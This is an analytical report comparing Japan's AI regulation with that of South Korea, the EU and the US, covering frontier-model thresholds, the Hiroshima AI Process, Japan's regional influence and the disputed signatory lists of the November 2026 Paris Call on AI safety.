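In 2025 Japan imposed no binding AI-specific duties on companies for any high-risk use, so the lack of a duty for one particular use is weak evidence of attitudes to being judged by a machine. South Korea, which also has a strong robotics industry and a fast-ageing population, counts recruitment among its "high-impact" uses and requires human oversight of them. The LDP devoted a chapter of its white paper to what only humans can do, and insisted that people must keep final responsibility for certain values as AI takes over intellectual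 work.

A Japanese case supports the same conclusion. In 2019 it emerged that the job-hunting site Rikunabi had sold employers AI-generated predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. The public was angry, the privacy regulator issued a formal recommendation and the operator closed the service. The authorities acted after the fact and under existing law, as Habuka says Japan does, but the reaction does not suggest a country at ease with AI scoring people. Japan's general preference for guidance over mandates explains the lack of an oversight duty well enough without an appeal to culture.

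### South Korea's different middle course

South Korea has a better claim than Japan to the middle position on everyday uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a spectrum in which the EU is precautionary, Japan puts growth first, and Korea promotes AI while imposing targeted duties. Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It bans no uses outright, but providers of high-impact AI, in fields such as healthcare and energy, must have a risk management plan, protect users and explain results as far as the technology allows.

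*AI Governance in East Asia* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) adds two duties to this list: assessing in advance how a high-impact system will affect basic rights, and labelling AI-generated content. Companies can be fined for failing to tell users that a high-impact or generative product is based on AI. Japan's Act has no risk categories and none of these obligations, though both countries set up a high-level AI body and want to strengthen their industries.

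Korea's sanctions are mild, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If Faisal is right that Japan plans a fine of up to 100 million yen, that would be about thirty times as large, and the Forum's ordering of the two countries would still hold for scope but not for penalties. Korea's duties apply to hospitals, lenders and employers across the economy, while Japan's would apply to a small number of powerful services. Korea also has some further safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation.

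Korea's stricter AI law has not distanced it from the United States. In the Carnegie article *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) argue that Seoul aligns with the United States to gain leverage. Korean companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's AI chips need, and the two governments agreed in October 2025 to cooperate on everything from hardware to standards. Korea is also funding its own models. Its Indigenous AI Foundation Model Project, launched in July 2025, requires entrants to design and train a model from scratch, and the search company Naver was eliminated because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

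Korea wants independence from foreign developers, but its companies are tying themselves ever more closely to American ones. Draudt-Véjares and Lee warn that Korea could be vulnerable if the United States pulled back from the region. They also doubt that the domestic plans will be easy to carry out, since more than half of the national utility's grid projects are behind schedule.

Japan's ruling party, the LDP, describes its strategy as a move from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". It argues that a country gains little from a domestic general model if others control the chips, electricity, data and cloud services around it. It says Japan should secure the areas it cannot risk losing, such as defence and critical infrastructure, buy good foreign technology in other areas, and make itself hard to replace. The party points to Japan's 28% share of the world market for chip-making equipment,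 second to the American share, and its 78% share of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits.

The slogan does little to distinguish Japan from Korea. The Diplomat (2025), a magazine on Asian affairs, explains that sovereign AI in Korea already means capability across the whole chain, from semiconductors and power to data centres and services. Both countries also want to be indispensable suppliers, and Japan has not given up on domestic models. The LDP cites a budget of 387.3 billion yen for a multimodal foundation model for robots and other machines, and wants Japanese agent technology to match the world's top models on a leading index by 2027. The clearer difference is that Korea required independence from foreign models in its flagship competition, while the LDP treats domestic production as a means to be used selectively.

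### A frontier model under each set of rules

Rules for the most capable models differ first in how they define which models are covered. The EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to a comparison that Japan's working group received in November 2026, reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

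A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but outside California's law. In the EU, its provider would have to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, unless it persuaded the regulator that these duties should not apply. At twice that compute, the model would also reach California's threshold. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state.

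Under an order of 2 June 2026, US federal officials will develop a different test, a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, to identify "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government early access to these models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The White House fact sheet states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release.

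Japan's outline resembles this federal approach in one respect, since it too would select models by capability. The working group is also considering an exemption for specialised services that carry little risk, but it has not yet set the capability threshold.

| | EU | California | US federal government | Japan's 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which models** | Presumption from 10²⁵ operations | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Cyber capability on a classified benchmark | Capability and use in Japan; no figure yet |
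| **Force** | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Binding if the Diet passes the bill |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million | None for declining to take part | 100 million yen, according to Faisal |

A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can work out before training whether it applies. A capability threshold follows the danger more closely but depends on tests that may give unclear results. Japan's working group also promised clear standards and predictable duties, so it will probably have to publish at least some of the tests it means to use, or name the covered services itself.

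### How the reference points moved

The middle position between the European Union and the United States looked different when the LDP's working group wrote its draft bill. In their slides of February 2024, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues told the party that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal regulation of frontier models. They cited the political agreement on the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order, though they noted that the order bound only federal agencies. Binding rules would have put Japan in line with other governments at the time, but Trump had repealed Biden's order by the time the AI Promotion Act passed.

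EU and US AI policy changed again in 2026, in different directions. The EU's postponement eased the pressure on providers of hiring tools and other high-risk systems but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The US federal government chose voluntary cooperation, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January and New York also passed frontier legislation. Comparing Japan with "the United States" is therefore unclear unless the analyst specifies the federal government or a particular state.

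If the Diet passed the amendment as outlined, Japan would still be close to federal American policy on ordinary uses of AI. For example, nothing would change for an employer using a scoring tool. For frontier models, Japan would join the EU and California in imposing duties before any harm occurs, which would weaken Habuka's distinction between Europe's focus on process and Japan's focus on outcomes. Some of that distinction would remain in enforcement, because the EU can fine a provider directly for breaching a safety duty, while Japan could penalize one only after it failed to report or defied an order.

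The reported fine is closer to California's than to Europe's, where the €15 million figure alone is more than twenty times as high. For a company with billions in revenue, 100 million yen is a small sum. The power to demand information and issue orders would probably matter more than the fine, if Japan can make foreign companies obey.

The extra burden will depend largely on whether Japan accepts work companies have already done for other regulators. Anthropic proposed to the working group that one model evaluation and one report should be valid in several countries, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards the legal duty. The outline, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it, includes a promise to align Japan's rules with those abroad but does not settle whether Japan will accept such work.

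American politics could shift Japan's position further. A December 2025 executive order targeted the patchwork of state AI laws, and Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan federal draft that would temporarily override some of them. If Congress overrode California's frontier law without replacing its duties, Japan would have binding rules for American developers that California could no longer enforce.

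## Has Japan's approach influenced other countries?

Japan has persuaded many governments to support voluntary international principles for AI, but there is little evidence that any of them copied its AI law. Discussions of Japan's influence often fail to distinguish between countries that join a forum Japan leads, countries that borrow Japanese rules, and countries that reach similar rules on their own. Joining a forum is easy to document but requires little of a government. Borrowed rules would be much better evidence of influence, but examples are hard to find.

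### The Hiroshima AI Process

The forum grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders launched in May 2023. Their digital ministers endorsed the main texts that December. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a May 2024 CSIS report by Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, of Hitotsubashi University, describes the four parts of the package: an OECD study of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, 12 guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on topics such as labelling AI-generated content.

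The code turns 11 of the principles into more detailed instructions, leaving out the one on responsible use. Developers should test their systems before and after release, protect them against theft, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, and publish what the systems can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents and fund safety research. The code has no legal force, and it does not define the systems it covers beyond the phrase "the most advanced AI systems".

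Companies may still follow a code like this as good practice, contracts may refer to it, and courts may consult it when they decide who is liable for harm. Governments can also write it into their own rules, as Japan did when it put the guiding principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. Habuka and Socol de la Osa hoped that Canada would do something similar through a planned AI law, and they saw President Biden's executive order as another opportunity. Both opportunities ended in January 2025, when the Canadian bill lapsed and Trump revoked the order.

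They also found that the code overlapped heavily with what every G7 member was already doing. This overlap helps interoperability but makes the code's influence hard to measure. Because the code drew on existing national policies, a G7 country's rules can resemble it without having been influenced by it.

Countries outside the G7 can join the Friends Group, which Kishida launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members. By March 2026 it had 66 members and 38 partner organisations, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The process now reaches well beyond rich democracies. Countries including Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Indonesia and Peru sent ministers or officials of similar rank to that meeting in Tokyo, though only 34 of the 66 members took part.

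A country joins by supporting "the spirit" of the process and does not have to change any law. Finland, which applies the EU AI Act, also sent a minister to Tokyo. Membership is therefore almost no evidence of whether a government prefers Japan's light regulation.

The group's plans are similarly loose. In its action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set out projects that members and partners would carry out voluntarily. Some were new, such as AI courses that the World Bank and Japan would run for member countries. Others were things companies did anyway. Autodesk, a design software company, listed the 40 or so "transparency cards" it had already published about its products. A South Korean preparatory school offered to study how the process fits the way schools govern themselves.

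### What developers tell the OECD

In February 2025, the process added a reporting framework that the G7 had worked out the year before, during Italy's presidency. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes it as a mechanism for checking and reporting how developers who have volunteered to follow the code apply it. Developers answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

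Nineteen organisations published first reports in 2025. Anthropic uses the framework to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not in the first group. That is a serious gap from Tokyo's point of view, because one scenario behind the 2024 draft bill was a powerful model that the government knew nothing about, from a company outside the process, and voluntary reports cannot help with that case.

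In March 2026 the OECD announced a pilot to revise the framework, and smaller companies have less to report under the new version. This should bring in more reports, though it seems unlikely that Meta stayed out because of the form's length.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa had wanted a more demanding code. They thought the existing one "lacks specificity", and in the CSIS report they suggested that the G7 add:

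- a shared glossary, and criteria for deciding which systems count as advanced, such as training computation or the size of the dataset
- a list of typical risks, with categories like the EU's "systemic risk"
- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents
- certification, repeated audits and guidance on when a person should oversee a system
- limits on how governments themselves use AI
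- remedies for people whom AI harms, possibly with a lighter burden of proof for victims

They also wanted the code to cover companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), a journal version, presents the proposals as a way to strengthen human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The OECD framework has since supplied a common format for transparency reports. Incident reporting has moved more slowly, and in November 2026 governments and companies were still discussing how to classify incidents. The proposals on remedies and the burden of proof would be the hardest to adopt, because countries would probably have to change their liability laws. A code with certification and audits would be more useful to a regulator, but it might well have attracted fewer than 66 supporters, a trade-off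 the two authors do not really address.

### A "third way", and a high ranking

Some writers treat the Hiroshima process as a distinct model of regulation. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Callegari and Alaamer borrow another study's description of it as a "third way" that relies on soft law, openness and stewardship instead of strict enforcement. They argue that it suits countries still building their AI institutions, because those countries can adopt shared principles before they legislate.

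The practical argument is reasonable, but the label is less so, because soft law was already common among Japan's allies. The same article describes Britain as relying on principles that existing regulators apply, and the United States as combining voluntary frameworks with state and federal initiatives. The Hiroshima process adds an agreed international text and a public place to report on adherence to it. A country can use both whether its own law is strict or mild.

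Japan also does well in the AI Index of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group that assesses the AI policies of 90 countries against democratic values. In the 2026 edition, Japan stayed in the top tier while South Korea dropped to the second for the first time, according to an opinion article in Herald Business, a Korean newspaper. One important reason was that Japan had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Japan also receives credit in the index for taking part in international rule-making, including the Hiroshima process, which helps explain why it ranked above South Korea, whose AI law is much more demanding.

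The ranking is weak evidence of influence because it measures a country's commitments, not their effect elsewhere. CAIDP is also a partner of the Friends Group and has offered to publicise the Hiroshima process's achievements in its newsletter. The Herald Business article overstates Japan's regulation by describing the AI Promotion Act as requiring developers to adopt governance frameworks and make their systems fair and safe, duties the Act does not contain.

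In 2016, when Japan last held the G7 presidency before Hiroshima, Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, raised AI governance at a G7 meeting. The same article says this eventually led to the OECD's AI principles of 2019. Takaichi gave a similar account of 2016 in a March 2026 message to the Friends Group, recalling that Japan had proposed an international discussion and drawn up principles for AI development. If the link to the OECD is right, this may be Japan's most lasting influence on AI policy. But Takaichi is not a neutral source, and neither account establishes how much of the OECD text came from Japan.

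### Have other Asian governments borrowed from Japan?

South Korea did not copy Japan's AI Promotion Act. Its National Assembly passed its own AI law in December 2024, five months before the Diet passed the Japanese Act, and included duties and fines that the Japanese Act lacks.

Taiwan and Japan both have a habit of passing basic laws, which explains the similarity between their AI acts at least as well as imitation does. Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. Like Japan's, it states principles and organises the work of government without penalising companies. But the Taiwanese government had released a first draft in July 2024, when the study group that shaped the Japanese Act was only beginning its meetings.

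Vietnam also passed an AI law in December 2025. It sorts AI systems by risk and puts duties on the companies that supply and use the riskier ones, so it is closer to the laws of the EU and South Korea than to Japan's. Vietnamese officials may well have studied the Japanese Act along with others, but they did not adopt its central approach.

The evidence from Southeast Asia is better, and it concerns the Hiroshima process, not the Act. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has its own voluntary guide to AI governance, which it later expanded to cover generative AI. Under the Friends Group's action plan, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the Japanese communications ministry are leading work to map the Hiroshima code against the expanded guide. This kind of mapping identifies where two separate texts agree. It could lead ASEAN to revise its guide, but it does not show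 that ASEAN took the guide from Japan.

Thailand went a little further. Its foreign ministry planned a workshop to test an OECD policy toolkit and gather Southeast Asian views "to align with HAIP [the Hiroshima AI Process] and the OECD AI Principles". The ministry was stating in writing that it wants regional policy to move towards a framework Japan promoted. But this is only a workshop, and Japan is hosting it with the OECD and Britain. Callegari and Alaamer similarly report that the Hiroshima process supports ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, but they draw on discussions at an event their own organisation held in Kuala Lumpur.

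Japan has mostly borrowed from other countries on binding rules. Both the drafters of the 2024 bill and the 2026 working group looked to American and European examples.

### Do Seoul and Tokyo now make the decisions that matter?

Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, make the boldest case for Japan's importance. Writing in August 2026 for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), the two former American diplomats argue that Seoul and Tokyo will make the most consequential decisions about AI governance for at least the next eighteen months. They reason that Brussels and Washington have both stepped back from binding rules, while Japan and South Korea are writing rules and building new institutions at the same time.

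Haggard and McKinney argue only that neither Washington nor Beijing is producing a framework that other governments could adopt. They accept that both still have the most power over AI, especially over whether developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. They also mention California's frontier law and the EU's surviving duties on general-purpose models. They reject the idea of a single "Asian model" and treat the two countries as separate experiments.

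Haggard and McKinney argue that the rest of the world should care because of Japan and South Korea's place in the supply chain. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory used to train frontier models. Japanese companies dominate the production of silicon wafers for chips and of inspection equipment for advanced lithography (the printing of circuits), and Japan leads the world in making industrial robots. They write that standards set at such chokepoints "carry weight far beyond their borders".

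This reasoning does not explain how supplying memory or wafers would give a country influence over AI rules elsewhere. A company that sells wafers has little reason to ask how its customers' customers test their AI models, and neither country makes exports of memory or wafers conditional on AI safety. A government could impose such a condition, but it would hurt its own exporters and might provoke the United States, on which both countries rely for security. Industrial strength may win Japan a hearing in negotiations, but it does not spread Japanese AI rules abroad the way a large consumer market can.

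Haggard and McKinney's point about market access is stronger. South Korea's law applies to foreign AI systems that affect its market and requires major foreign developers to appoint a local representative, so developers that want Korean users have to pay attention to it. Japan had no comparable leverage over them in August 2026. Haggard and McKinney write as if both countries' statutes covered incident reporting and evaluation methods, but Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no duty to report incidents. The amendment that the Japanese government outlined three months later would add one and would cover foreign providers, so their argument may describe Japan better in a few years than it did when they made it.

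Japan's influence also depends on enough capable officials. Ichikawa saw the government's limited in-house expertise as a threat to Japan's leadership. Takaichi's plan to enlarge Japan's AISI is partly a response to this shortage.

The institute and its South Korean counterpart already belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Haggard and McKinney count this as a sign that the two countries are converging by choice. They credit the British institute with leading the science of evaluation. They also note that nearly all methods for testing models were developed in English, and that a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. Japan could contribute most by working on this problem.

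### Did Takaichi refuse to sign the Paris Call?

Japan's willingness to lead seemed to come into question in November 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI security that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on advanced AI. Two days later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed it.

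The lists of signatories conflict:

| | Countries | Japan | Sakana AI, a Japanese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canadian government, 9 November** | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Not listed | Listed |
| **Dutch government, 10 November** | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Listed | Not listed |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) names the same six. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a longer list.

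Japan probably did sign, perhaps after the meeting. The Canadian government noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was being updated, and the Dutch list is dated a day later. The Canadian text may also be an earlier draft, because it omits "verification" from the urgent priorities, while the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it. Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list is harder to explain and leaves some doubt about how carefully either list was compiled.

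Takaichi joined the Paris meeting online and said that cyberattacks and loss of control over AI made international cooperation essential, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The report does not mention the declaration or give a reason for refusing it. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, which Japanese law did not yet provide for. The government was already working on an amendment that would do some of this, so the legal gap might explain Japan's hesitation, but the explanation is not very persuasive.

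The declaration itself is modest evidence of Japanese influence. It lists the Hiroshima process first among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, ahead of the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. France had also endorsed the process earlier in 2026. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary of a joint statement, the two governments agreed that it was important to promote international governance in line with the process. Macron also backed Takaichi's wish to hold an AI summit in Japan, which she repeated at the November meeting.
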